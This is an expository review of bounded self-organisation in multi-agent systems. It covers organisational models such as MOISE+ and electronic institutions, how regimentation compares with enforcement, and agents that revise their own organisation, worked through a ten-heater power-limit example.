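# Bounded autonomous adaptation in multi-agent systems: self-organisation within organisational constraints

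## What self-organisation is and why designers want to limit it

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that share an environment and affect one another. In some of these systems, agents can swap tasks, form and dissolve groups, or change which neighbours they deal with while the system runs, without outside instruction. Computer scientists call this self-organisation. It suits problems whose conditions change faster than a designer can issue new instructions, such as traffic or electricity demand. It also makes it harder to guarantee that a system is safe, because the agents might reorganise it into something dangerous. Researchers on bounded adaptation want to let agents reorganise while ensuring that certain conditions always hold.

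### Agents, organisations and emergence

An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. *A Survey of Self-organisation Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Vasilakos, 2017) gives the simple example of a thermostat, which has one rule for turning the heating on when its sensor reads too cold and another for turning it off when the temperature is fine. LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model, are far more elaborate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes them as running a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats.

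By Reid and colleagues' definition, two agents form a multi-agent system if one can change what the other does or knows, whether through a message or a file that both edit. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found many agents but few systems that connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to parallel workers.

The organisation of a multi-agent system is the arrangement of who does what, who answers to whom and who talks to whom. In 2009 Picard, Hübner and colleagues pointed out in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers use the word in two senses. It can mean a stable pattern of joint activity, which may exist only from an observer's point of view, or a formal structure that someone has specified. For example, a visitor to a school may observe a different organisation from the one its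 documents describe. The formal structure is called an organisational model. It explicitly describes roles, groups, goals and norms, and is kept separate from the agents' code. A role is a position an agent can take up, with its own permissions, duties and links to other roles. A norm is a rule stating what a role is obliged, permitted or forbidden to do.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby seems to have been the first to use the term "self-organising", in 1947, for systems that change their own organisation instead of having an outsider change it. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) reports the definition most often repeated for software, which came from a European working group. It defines self-organisation as a process that lets a system change its organisation while running, without explicit external command. The paper calls self-organisation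 strong when there is no central control inside the system either, so that the change in structure comes entirely from the members' local interactions. It is weak when some member directs the rest, as a termite queen does when her scent determines how far away the workers build.

De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, allow a self-organising system to receive external data so long as the data carries no instructions. A computer that configures its own drivers when someone plugs in a device is self-organising, but one whose owner has to install them is not. They add that whether a system counts as self-organising depends on where one draws its boundary. This matters because many of the designs in this field add a supervising program that corrects the agents. If the boundary encloses only the agents, the supervisor is directing them from outside, but if it encloses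 the supervisor as well, the result is weak self-organisation.

Emergence is the appearance of a system-level pattern or function that no single agent was programmed to produce. Ants drop scent as they walk and tend to follow it, so a short path to food forms although no ant has a map. De Wolf and Holvoet think it is a mistake to treat emergence and self-organisation as synonyms, as writers often do. Agents that each carry a plan of the whole and elect a leader to run it are organising themselves, but nothing novel emerges. The volume of a gas emerges from its particles, although a gas at rest is not organising itself. Most systems that interest engineers show both.

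Emergent behaviour is awkward for designers because it can be unwanted, as a traffic jam is, and they cannot simply predict it from the agents' rules. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) still finds the term "emergence" hard to define and describes simulation as the only way to know what will occur.

### Ten heaters on one supply

A small case makes the difficulty concrete. Ten rooms share a 60 kW power supply. Each has a heating agent that can draw up to 10 kW. Demand shifts from day to day, as people use different rooms and the weather changes, so no fixed division of the power stays right for long. The 60 kW limit must hold anyway. Writing p₁ to p₁₀ for the ten draws, the requirement is

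p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≤ 60 kW, at every moment.

An invariant is a condition that a system is meant to satisfy at all times. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, contrasts invariant goals with transient ones, such as charging a battery to 80%, which an agent can reach and then set aside. He also notes that invariants prevent bad outcomes without producing good ones. For example, ten heaters that never switch on stay within the limit but provide no heat.

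Suppose an engineer tests each of the ten heating agents alone, checking that it never draws more than 10 kW and that it switches off when the room is warm. All ten pass, but together they can draw 100 kW, which is over the 60 kW limit. If each heater is either off or at full power, 176 of the 1,024 possible combinations break the limit, because they have seven or more heaters on. If the heaters ran independently, each on half of the time, the total would exceed 60 kW about 17% of the time.

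Real heaters do not act independently, which makes the problem worse. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied data from owners of smart thermostats. According to S&P Global (2022), average energy use in the New York homes jumped 40% around 6:05 in the morning, just after many thermostats had switched on. In a passage quoted by Industrial News, Lee and Zhang blame thermostat control that aims only to save energy in each home and has unplanned effects on the wider grid. One of the researchers told Utility Dive that this was not yet a problem for the grid, since few homes had heat pumps, but that it would become one as heating went electric. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) simulates another cause of such peaks. Each household planned its heating against the same electricity prices, so households picked similar hours and total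 demand swung sharply. Coordinating them cut the morning peak by 26% and the evening peak by 28%.

A system of sound agents can fail in ways other than overload. Sifakis argues that large systems of agents can deadlock, with every agent waiting for another, or livelock, with every agent busy but none making progress, even when each agent is demonstrably safe on its own. His example is a self-driving car that helps to jam the road by putting its own progress first. The heaters can deadlock too. Suppose each must reserve 10 kW before starting, but reserves 6 kW first and then 4 kW, holding the first part while it waits for the second. If all ten reserve their first 6 kW together, they take up the whole 60 kW. No heater can then reserve its remaining 4 kW, so every room stays cold even though the limit is never exceeded.

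Sifakis's position paper reports no experiment on this point, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe. Guidance written in 2026 reflects this. Reid and colleagues write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviour that arises between agents even after each has passed its own evaluation. LLM agents have a similar weakness to the one in the six o'clock problem. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second agent is a weaker check on the first than it appears to be.

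A simple solution is to cap each of the ten heaters at 6 kW. Their total can then never exceed 60 kW, so testing each agent alone is enough to prove that the whole system is safe. But when only three rooms are in use, they get 18 kW between them when they could have had 30, and 42 kW goes unused. Designers who want adaptation want those three rooms to have the extra power, but once one room's allowance depends on what the others are doing, testing each agent alone is no longer enough.

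Ten heaters are few enough for one central controller to manage. Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, compared central control with alternatives in a simulation of 100 offices drawing cold air from a single pipe, where whatever one office uses is lost to the offices further along. An auction designed by earlier researchers did better than independent local controllers. Ygge and Akkermans attributed its success to building-wide information that its agents had before bidding began, and a conventional controller with building-wide data did much better than the auction. They then built a different market, in which each agent used only its own data and communicated through prices, and it performed as well as that controller. So rooms can share well without a central planner, provided that some channel carries each room's demand to the rest. But the study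 measured how evenly the offices kept to their chosen temperatures, and the offices could not use more cold air than the pipe supplied. The ten heaters have no such pipe, so something in the design has to hold them to 60 kW.

### Adaptable or checkable

Picard and colleagues sort designs into four types, according to whether the designer starts from the agents or the organisation and whether the agents hold any representation of the organisation they belong to. In an agent-centred design, the engineer writes each agent's local behaviour, and any organisation emerges when the agents run. In an organisation-centred design, the engineer first specifies the organisation as a separate entity, then fits the agents to it.

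| | Agents unaware of the organisation | Agents aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-centred | Ant colony | Contract net |
| Organisation-centred | MASE | MOISE+ |

The ant colony is an example of swarms in general. Nothing in an ant describes the colony. In the contract net, an agent announces a job, other agents bid for it, and the announcer picks one. Each agent can build up a picture of the neighbours it depends on, but none sees the whole organisation. MASE is a software-engineering method in which the designer specifies the organisation before anyone codes the agents, which comply with it because it is built into them. Picard and colleagues are inconsistent about this cell. They say at one point that the agents know nothing of the organisation, and at another that the agents can reason about it but cannot modify it. On both accounts, changes have to go through the designer. MOISE+ is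 a language for describing an organisation in a form that agents can consult at run time and, in some systems, alter. Picard and colleagues reserve the word "reorganisation" for explicit changes of this kind, whether to the specification or to who holds which role.

They argue more broadly that the two traditions tend towards opposite ends of a spectrum, from full adaptation to full checkability. At the adaptive end, the designer writes only local rules, which don't specify what the whole system will do. Engineers therefore have nothing to compare its behaviour against, and no assurance that it will ever settle. At the checkable end, engineers can verify the system against a specification, but somebody had to write that specification in advance, and nobody can foresee every reorganisation the system will need.

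The heater example shows both losses. A timetable that lets rooms 1 to 6 heat in the morning and rooms 5 to 10 in the afternoon is quick to check, because at most six heaters can run at once, drawing no more than 60 kW. But if rooms 7, 8 and 9 are cold in the morning, the timetable leaves them unheated. Ten agents that learn by trial and error when to heat would probably soon learn to heat those rooms, but their designer could not say beforehand how much total power they might draw while learning.

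This argument is based on how the designs work, without measurements, and a single line may be too simple a picture because a system can be rigid in one respect and loose in another. The 60 kW limit forbids 176 of the 1,024 on-off combinations and allows the other 848, so an engineer might hope to check the limit and leave the choice among those 848 to the agents. Picard and colleagues allow for positions in between, where an engineer can check part of the system, or all of it under stated assumptions. They suggest that a written organisation could set boundaries for emergent behaviour through two kinds of constraint. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, as a circuit that physically cannot pass more than 60 kW would. Enforcement leaves the action possible but detects and sanctions it, which lets agents try arrangements that the designer had not thought of. Enforcement is weaker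 for a limit that must never fail, because the sanction comes after the overload.

### Five places to put the limit

Work on this problem goes by several names, mainly "controlled self-organisation" but also "guided self-organisation". Researchers use these terms loosely. Picard and colleagues apply "controlled self-organisation" to problem-solving programs whose agents take on roles the designer defined beforehand, while other researchers reserve it for systems with a supervising layer. Across these differences in terminology, researchers take five positions on where the limit belongs.

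- In a written organisation: designers set down roles and norms, for instance that at most six rooms may hold the role "heating at full power", and the agents adapt only inside them.
- In an organisation that agents may revise: the rules are explicit, but when they stop fitting, the agents can change them by a set procedure, perhaps adding a half-power role for mild days.
- In local rules: nobody writes down the whole, and each heater follows a simple rule about what it can sense nearby, chosen so that the total stays under 60 kW.
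- In a supervising layer: the heaters organise themselves as they like while a separate observer measures the total draw and a controller steps in when it gets too close to the limit.
- In fixed higher rules: the rooms agree among themselves who heats when, and can renegotiate it as often as they want, but they cannot touch the rule that caps the total.

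## The case for a written organisation

Companies and governments limit what people do by writing down positions, duties and rules. A company can replace its accountant without redesigning its accounts department. Designers who favour a written organisation want the same arrangement for software agents. They put the roles, goals and norms in a file that people can read and a program can interpret, and the agents adapt only within the limits it sets.

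A designer can check such a file before any agent runs. For instance, a line allowing at most six rooms to heat at once is enough to keep the system within the 60 kW limit. If the limit is instead spread across ten agents' programs, an engineer has to read them all and work out how they interact. In *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) relay the software researcher Danny Weyns's argument that it is very complex to engineer agents that must organise the system as well as do their own jobs. They also pass on a list of situations where a designed organisation matters most, including those with large numbers of agents, shared resources and little slack. Ten heaters are not many, but they share a supply that has little slack on a cold morning.

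A written organisation also lets agents from different developers join the same system. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) addresses open systems, which any agent may enter. Different people write these agents, in different programming languages and for their own purposes, so nobody can assume that the agents will follow the rules. If the organisation is published, a new agent's programmer can look up what each role requires, and the host can check the agent's actions without seeing its code.

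Auction houses near Mediterranean harbours sell fish by lowering the price about four times a second until somebody bids. Buyers had to be in the hall, so a company following several auctions had to send someone to each. *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) describes MASFIT, a system that lets software agents bid remotely in several auctions at once. The agents reach each auction only through a layer of software that applies the written rules. They get the same information and the same chances to bid as the people in the hall, and the auction houses did not have to change how they worked. Sierra and colleagues built the tools behind MASFIT and give no performance figures, so their account is evidence that engineers can build such a system, but little evidence of how well one runs.

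The main attraction of a written organisation is that it can guarantee some invariants, properties that hold whatever the agents do within the rules. Picard and colleagues give this as the advantage of starting from the organisation. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a very simple version called a social law, which is fixed before the system runs and restricts what agents may do in each situation. If warehouse robots all keep to one-way lanes, for example, no two will meet head-on, and they need not negotiate or know where the others are going. Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for laws that still let every agent reach its goals, which excludes preventing collisions by banning all movement. They proved that finding such a law is computationally hard in general.

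### MOISE+ and its three parts

Organisational models add shared goals to this idea, along with roles, so that rules can differ from job to job. One of the most detailed is MOISE+, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier set out in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (2002). Earlier models usually described either a system's structure or its work, but MOISE+ describes both and adds a third part that connects them. The Moise software now comes with JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems.

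**The structural part** covers roles and groups. In Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, the running example is a football team made up of a defence group and an attack group. The defence needs exactly one goalkeeper and three backs, and may also have a leader. Three kinds of link can run from one role to another:

- acquaintance, which lets an agent know who holds the other role;
- communication, which also lets it send them messages;
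- authority, which adds the right to direct them.

An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has listed them as compatible. A back may also be leader, for example, but not goalkeeper. A role can inherit from a more general one, so the coach, who has authority over "player", also has authority over every role that inherits from it.

Hübner (2013), in *Moise specifications*, gives the formal definitions. A group is well formed when, for every role ρ in it,

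min(ρ) ≤ number of agents playing ρ ≤ max(ρ),

and when the number of subgroups of each kind is also within its limits and each subgroup is itself well formed. The two limits work differently. By default, the software blocks any agent that tries to take a role already at its maximum. A role below its minimum blocks nobody from joining or leaving an idle group, but the group cannot take responsibility for any work until it has enough members.

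The functional part describes that work as a tree of goals, which Hübner and colleagues call a scheme. The designer splits goals into smaller ones and specifies whether agents must achieve them in sequence, may achieve them in parallel, or should choose exactly one. In the team's rehearsed attack, a player first gets the ball, then three players move into position in parallel, and the passes and the shot follow in order. The designer groups goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on every goal in it. The software notifies the committed agents when each goal becomes available, so their programmers don't have to write messages to coordinate them.

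*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) distinguishes achievement goals, which an agent reports as done, from maintenance goals, which it pursues for as long as the scheme runs. "Warm the room to 19°C" would be an achievement goal, and "keep it at 19°C" a maintenance goal.

**The deontic part** connects roles to missions. ("Deontic" means concerned with duty and permission.) Hübner defines a norm as a tuple

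⟨id, c, ρ, d, m, ttf⟩,

where *id* is a label. When condition *c* holds, agents playing role *ρ* must, or may, commit to mission *m* within the time *ttf*. The entry *d* sets which of the two applies. There is no separate entry for prohibitions, because by default an agent can commit only to missions that its role permits or obliges it to take. In the football example, backs may take the first mission, while midfielders must take the second and attackers the third.

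Only the norms connect the structure to the goals, so a designer can change either one without changing the other, and then adjust the norms to fit.

### A specification for ten heaters

The shared-heating case needs eleven agents, one for each room and a coordinator. Rooms take turns to heat, in rounds of fifteen minutes.

| Part | What the designer writes | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Role *coordinator* | exactly 1 |
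| | Role *waiting*, a kind of *room* | 0 to 10 |
| | Role *heating*, a kind of *room* | 0 to 6 |
| | Link: *coordinator* has authority over *room* | |
| | Compatible roles: none | |
| Functional | Goals in sequence: report need, publish order, heat for 15 minutes | |
| | Mission *report* | 1 to 10 |
| | Mission *order* | exactly 1 |
| | Mission *heat* | 0 to 6 |
| Deontic | *room* must take *report* within 1 minute | |
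| | *coordinator* must take *order* within 1 minute | |
| | *heating* may take *heat* | |

At the start of a round, each room reports how cold it is and whether anyone is using it. The coordinator publishes a ranking of the rooms by need. The neediest rooms then give up the role *waiting* and request the role *heating*. The software grants the first six requests and rejects the seventh.

So far the file limits only who holds the title *heating*. A waiting room could still switch its heater on. To turn the rule into a limit on power, an engineer has to wire each heater through a switch that closes only while the software lists that room under *heating*. The total is then at most

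6 × 10 kW + 4 × 0 kW = 60 kW,

and this holds for any ten agents, including selfish or badly written ones. The proof does depend on the equipment. No heater may draw more than 10 kW, and a room's switch must open before its place passes to another room, or seven heaters will briefly draw 70 kW.

Reading the file also reveals problems unrelated to the limit. Suppose the designer had required all ten rooms to take the mission *report*, which seems the natural choice. If one room's agent crashed, the scheme would be a member short, so the software would not release any of the scheme's goals and no room would be told that its turn had come. Setting the minimum at one room avoids this.

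A harder problem is that no rule makes the rooms follow the coordinator's order. A greedy room could ask for *heating* first and keep the role round after round. Six such rooms would not overload the supply, but they would leave the other four cold. The specification gives the coordinator authority over the rooms, but authority was the only element of a MOISE+ specification that Hübner and colleagues' 2005 software did not guarantee. They thought that guaranteeing it would probably mean changing how the agents reason.

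The designer also has to know how the software interprets the file. The last norm in the table permits rooms in the role *heating* to take the mission *heat*. Suppose it obliged them to instead. The 2010 tutorial and Hübner's 2013 definitions both describe release 0.7 of the software, but they differ on when such an obligation ends. In the tutorial, it applies only until the mission has its minimum number of agents, which is zero here, so no room would ever have to take the mission. In the definitions, it continues until the mission reaches its maximum, so rooms would have to take the mission until six had done so.

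### Other written organisations

AGR (agent, group, role) requires the designer to specify much less. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) presents it as a minimal model that assumes nothing about how agents think. It mainly constrains which agents can interact. As *Towards an Integral Approach of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems* explains, agents can interact only inside a group in which they play a role, and the designer decides what a role means. Within a group, all members interact freely. An engineer could use AGR to keep a building's lift controllers from messaging its heaters, but would have to define separately what a heater in the role *heating* should do. In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) found AGR too informal for imposing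 roles on agents that learn, and used MOISE+ instead.

Virginia Dignum's OperA model centres on norms. *A Generic Agent Organisation Framework For Autonomic Systems*, by Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, describes it as a formal specification of an agent society's social, interaction, normative and communication structures. OperA leaves developers to decide how to build the agents. Kota and colleagues rule it out as a basis for self-organisation because the agents cannot alter the design.

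Electronic institutions, the approach behind MASFIT, constrain the conversations between agents. The designer draws scenes in a graphical tool called ISLANDER, and each scene has a protocol that fixes which role may send which message at which point. Further rules govern how agents move between scenes and what obligations they incur as they do so. A program called AMELI runs the institution and gives each agent a *governor*, a program that handles all the agent's communication with the others. In a test market that Esteva and colleagues show, a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The bid breaks a constraint in the specification, so AMELI rejects it, and BIGWire's governor reports the failure.

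An agent in an electronic institution can choose among valid messages, and its maker can build it in any way as long as it can open a communication channel to its governor. Obligations are looser than message rules, because the governor can block an invalid bid but cannot make a buyer pay. When a buyer accepts an offer, it acquires an obligation to pay, which the governor keeps on a list until the buyer pays.

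ISLANDER can confirm that a specification is structurally correct, for instance that its protocols are properly defined, but it cannot show how the institution will behave with agents in it. To find that out, Sierra and colleagues simulate it with different populations of agents and go back to the design if the results differ from what they expected. With written organisations generally, the designer can prove what the rules exclude but has to experiment to learn which of the permitted outcomes the agents will produce.

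### Blocking a breach or punishing it

Suppose six rooms are heating and a seventh requests 10 kW. With regimentation, a valve on the supply blocks the excess draw, and the seventh heater stays off. With enforcement, the seventh heater comes on, the total rises to 70 kW, a meter detects the breach, and the room gets a smaller allotment afterwards. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) lists both among the ways the MOISE+ software constrains agents. Regimentation is the default, so an action that would break a structural limit fails. If the designer adds a norm for that limit, the action goes through and some other agent is obliged to respond.

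Regimentation is possible only when the action passes through something the designer controls and a machine can recognise it. The slides *The role of Norms and Electronic Institutions* give an example from organ transplants. A regulation forbids discrimination by age among possible recipients, but no step in the hospital's procedure is called "discriminate", so a program has no single action to block. Physical barriers can also stop working. Silva, Ventura and Lima point out in *Institutional Environments* that a wall between two buildings amounts to a ban on visiting only as long as the robots cannot climb. Once they can, keeping the ban requires a written rule.

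Omissions are even harder to prevent. A valve can stop a room from heating, but it can't make the room's agent report the temperature honestly, so for most duties enforcement is the only choice.

Regimentation adds overhead because something has to check every action. In AMELI a message goes from the sender to its governor, then to the program managing the scene, then to the recipient's governor and finally to the recipient, which makes four steps instead of one. Ten heaters would need ten governors, a manager for each scene, a manager for each passage between scenes and a manager for the whole institution. At a fish auction where each price stands for a quarter of a second, the delay could matter. Esteva and colleagues argue that AMELI can cope with large numbers of agents because its parts can run on separate machines, but they report no timings.

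A valve also prevents breaches of the limit that a sensible person would allow. If a pipe in the seventh room is about to freeze, and the supply can tolerate 70 kW for ten minutes, it is best to exceed the limit for that long.

Enforcement would let the seventh room save its pipe and pay for it later. For this to work, the breach must be something that the building can survive, and the designer must be able to tell who committed it. One meter on the main supply would show 70 kW without identifying the room, so each room needs its own. The penalty must also outweigh the gain. Suppose a room that breaks the limit for an hour gets 10 kWh of extra heat, and the penalty cuts its allotment by 5 kW for four hours when it would have heated at full power, which costs it 20 kWh. If *q* is the chance of detection, breaking the rule pays whenever

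20*q* < 10,

that is, whenever the chance is below 50%. This assumes an agent that weighs future losses at all. A simple thermostat does not, and no fine will deter it.

Somebody also has to carry out the punishment. Hübner's formal example is a group of agents writing a paper, with one editor and up to five writers. If an agent misses a deadline, the editor must commit within three hours to a mission that contains the sanction. The same norm covers the editor's own deadlines, such as those for the title and the abstract. Since there is only one editor, a late editor has to punish itself. A designer can spot this problem by reading the file, and could fix it by adding a second role whose duty is to check on the editor.

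In the heating case, a penalised room might ignore its smaller allotment just as it ignored the limit. The penalty works only if a switch limits the room to that allotment, so this form of enforcement depends on some regimentation. Many practical designs combine the two from the start. Silva and colleagues note that the physical layout of a roundabout forces drivers to slow down and turn one way or the other, while a traffic rule determines which way.

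The valve is the right way to impose the 60 kW limit, but enforcement suits the coordinator's order of need, because a room that heats out of turn leaves others cold for a quarter of an hour and does no lasting harm. A designer could add a norm that any heating room below sixth place must take on a mission to give up its role within a minute, and could cut the allotment of rooms that refuse.

### Choices the designer leaves open

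The main objection to a written organisation, raised by Picard and colleagues, is that nobody can foresee every reorganisation the system will need. Hübner and colleagues favour written organisations but accept much of this objection. They write that an organisation can be so loose that it does nothing for the common purpose, or so stiff that it extinguishes the agents' autonomy, and that one that works well at first may stop suiting its environment as the environment changes.

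The usual reply is that a designer can fix a few limits and leave the rest to the agents. Ferber and colleagues make it a design principle that the organisation should specify the structure of the agents' activities but not how the agents behave within it. In the MOISE+ football example, the team must have exactly one leader, who can play in either defence or attack, so the designer does not have to know in advance which will be better in a given match.

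In the heater example, the timetable that reserves the morning for rooms 1 to 6 permits 2⁶ = 64 combinations of heaters on and off, while the specification above permits all 848 that stay within 60 kW. Both are written organisations that guarantee the limit. The timetable is more restrictive because its author decided which rooms could use their heaters, a choice that safety did not require.

This reply works if the designer anticipated the general kind of variation, such as in which rooms will be cold, but not if the agents need something the specification has no term for. On a mild day, all ten rooms might need only half power, drawing 50 kW in total. The supply could easily carry that, but the specification has no role for half power and allows only six rooms to heat.

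Adding the role turns out to be awkward. If *f* rooms heat at full power and *h* at half, the true limit is

10*f* + 5*h* ≤ 60.

MOISE+ sets a separate maximum for each role, and no pair of maximums matches this rule. Six rooms at full power are safe, and so are two at full power with eight at half. To allow both cases, the designer would need maximums of at least six rooms at full power and eight at half, but these would also allow six at full power with the other four at half, drawing 80 kW. A safe pair, such as three at full power and six at half, would prevent six rooms from running at full power on a cold morning when they need it. The designer can keep one set of limits for cold days and another for mild ones, but somebody then has to notice that the weather has changed and replace the file, unless the agents have the right to revise it.

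## The case for letting agents revise their organisation

The designer may not be available to replace the heating file when the weather turns mild, but the agents are, and they can detect which rooms are cold. Some researchers therefore keep the organisation explicit but let the agents change it while the system runs.

The idea is called organisational self-design, and it goes back to work on networks of problem-solving programs, such as *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination* (Corkill and Lesser, 1983). In the early version, as described in *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change* (So and Durfee, 1993), one powerful agent monitors the whole network's performance, designs alternative organisations and imposes the best one on the other agents. Later researchers also tried a local version, in which each agent adjusts its own activities and these adjustments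 together change the organisation.

So and Durfee use a toy task, adding up a list of numbers, to show why one organisation is not enough. An agent can add the whole list alone, hand out pairs of numbers to a row of helpers, or split the list in half and pass the halves down a tree of agents that do the same. If sending a message takes as long as handling one number, their formulas give these times:

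| Numbers to add | One agent | One row of helpers | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| 32 | 32 | 20 | 18 |

A network that receives lists of different lengths would perform best if it changed its structure to suit the length of the list. Slower messages would change the lengths at which it should switch, so a designer who doesn't know the future workload can't choose the best structure in advance.

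### Changing who does what, and changing the rules

Adding a half-power role changes the specification file, but passing the role *heating* from one room to another does not. Picard and colleagues note that changing the specification usually also forces a change in who holds which role, because the available roles are then different.

Whether agents swap roles or edit the file that defines them matters for safety. Once an engineer has proved that a file keeps the heaters under 60 kW, the proof covers every assignment of its roles, so agents can swap roles without invalidating it. If they edit the file, the proof doesn't cover the new version.

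Either kind of change involves four steps: monitoring, design, selection and execution. Monitoring is harder than it sounds, because a system can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its organisation. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, describe the problem with four sets of behaviours. *E* contains what the environment makes possible, *S* what the roles and links allow, *F* what the shared plans cover, and *P* what would achieve the system's purpose. A well-organised system satisfies at least

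E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅,

meaning that some behaviour is in all four sets. If *E* and *P* have nothing in common, the purpose is out of reach and no reorganisation will help. A football team facing unbeatable opponents is in this position. If a winning style of play exists but the roles rule it out, the team should change its roles, and if the roles allow it but the plans don't lead there, it should change its plans. In practice nobody can list these sets, so the monitor has to guess which case it is in from the results.

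In the design step, agents can pick from a library of ready-made organisations or invent a new one. Picard and colleagues point out that a library is useful only if somebody can match its entries to the failure, and that inventing an organisation means searching an enormous space. The selection step then needs some measure of which proposal is most promising. During execution, an agent may be halfway through its duties when the new organisation abolishes its role. Hübner and colleagues raised this problem in 2004 and knew of no work on it.

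### Reorganising as a job

Hübner and colleagues treat reorganisation as a cooperative task like any other and specify it in MOISE+. In the special group that carries it out, a *monitor* decides when the organisation needs to change, and a *historian* records every change. *Designers* propose new organisations, a *selector* picks one proposal, and an *organisation manager*, with authority over every agent, puts it into effect. Outside experts who join as designers must submit a proposal. Ordinary members may submit one, since they know from experience how the organisation works.

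Each proposal is a step-by-step plan of changes, such as "add this role, then remove that one". Designers therefore have to think about the order of the steps, and they can change one part of the organisation, such as the duties attached to a role, without changing the rest.

They tested the scheme on a simulated robot football team. Nine designers each had a standing proposal, such as enlarging the players' areas or switching to one back, one midfielder and three attackers. The selector learned by trial and error which proposal to accept, given the score and the stage of the match. Its reward was the goals the team scored after a change minus the goals it conceded. The team took about 480 matches to learn a good sequence of changes.

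The result shows little more than that the scheme can run. The team played the same opponent in every match, and Hübner and colleagues do not compare it with a team that kept a sensible formation throughout. The test also left out diagnosis, the hardest step. The monitor called for a reorganisation every 24,000 simulation steps, five times a match, whether the team was winning or losing.

### Agents that manage their own links

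In *Self-Organising Agent Organisations*, Kota, Gibbins and Jennings (2009) make every agent responsible for its own relations with the others, rather than relying on a special group, because they want the system to survive the loss of any member. They extended the method in *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations* (2012), which uses a university network as its example. A graphics computer needs map data about Seoul, but the owner of the machine that holds it has switched the machine off and gone on holiday. The graphics computer asks a neighbour, which forwards the request to another map computer and copies the data back. If this keeps happening, the graphics computer and the second map computer would do better to deal with each other directly.

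In the model, a task is a tree of jobs, each of which needs a particular service and an amount of computing. One example has five jobs, starting with 20 units of map analysis, after which other agents can draw the city (12 units) and fetch census data (3 units). An agent that finishes a job must find agents for the jobs that follow it. Each agent has a fixed capacity per time step, and any work beyond that waits. A task earns one point per unit of computing, minus one point for every time step of delay, so the example task earns 55 points if it finishes on time.

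Two agents that know of each other can have one of three relations:

- acquaintances, which pass no work to each other;
- peers, which know each other's services and occasionally pass work across;
- superior and subordinate, where the superior regularly passes work down and knows which services it can get from the subordinate and everyone below it.

An agent with a job to assign does it itself if it has the skill and the capacity. Otherwise it tries to pass the job to its subordinates. If none can take it, the agent queues the job for itself, provided it has the skill. If it lacks the skill, it tries its peers and finally hands the job back to a superior. The model forbids loops of authority because a job could circulate in one for ever.

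Links save time by shortening the chain between an agent with a job and an agent that can do it, but they also take up time because an agent has to look through its links whenever it places a job. In the experiments, considering one link took 0.5 units of computing. Each message deducted 0.25 points, and each change to a relation deducted 1 point.

To decide whether a change would pay, two agents *x* and *y* look back over their history and estimate how things would have gone with a different relation. They add up five effects:

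V = Δload(x) + Δload(y) + Δload(others) + Δmessages + Δchange.

Savings count as positive and extra costs as negative. Leaving the relation alone scores 0, and the pair takes whichever option scores highest.

Suppose the graphics computer is considering whether to make the map computer its subordinate. It has run for 100 time steps, had more work than it could handle in 40 of them, and placed 50 jobs. Of those jobs, 20 reached the map computer through the neighbour, each adding 0.5 units of load to the neighbour and requiring one extra message. The new link would add 2 units of load to the map computer. Kota and colleagues estimate the extra load on the superior, here the graphics computer, as the load from considering one link, times the jobs placed, times the share of time it was overloaded. The inputs in this example are invented, but the cost settings come from the experiments.

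| Effect | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the graphics computer | −0.5 × 50 × 40/100 | −10 |
| Load on the map computer | assumed | −2 |
| Load on the neighbour | 20 × 0.5 | +10 |
| Messages | 20 × 0.25 | +5 |
| Changing the relation | | −1 |
| **Total** | | **+2** |

The total is above 0, so the new relation is better than no change, and the pair adopts it unless becoming peers scores higher. With only 10 forwarded jobs, the total would be −5.5 and the new relation would be worse than no change. The break-even point lies between 17 and 18 jobs.

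These calculations also use capacity, 0.25 units for each acquaintance an agent considers. An agent therefore uses its spare capacity for them and picks acquaintances at random. A busy agent considers at least one per time step, and more if its recent deliberations led to changes. In a variant where every agent considered all its acquaintances at every step, the organisation lost money once each deliberation took enough capacity.

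An agent that has just joined has no history on which to base its decisions. Kota and colleagues let an overloaded agent find the service it most needs and cannot get from its subordinates, then recruit a random acquaintance that offers that service. The 2012 version also gives recent events more weight than old ones, for organisations whose members gain or lose skills.

### How well the method works

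Kota and colleagues measured profit, the points agents earned minus deductions for messages and changed relations. The upper bound was an always up-to-date central directory of every agent's skills and workload, which agents could consult instantly and without a deduction. The lower bound was an organisation that changed relations at random. In 2009 their method earned on average about 80% of the upper bound, which was 15 percentage points more than random change, and its largest lead was 40 percentage points. In 2012 it again averaged about 80%, and its average lead over random change was 20 percentage points.

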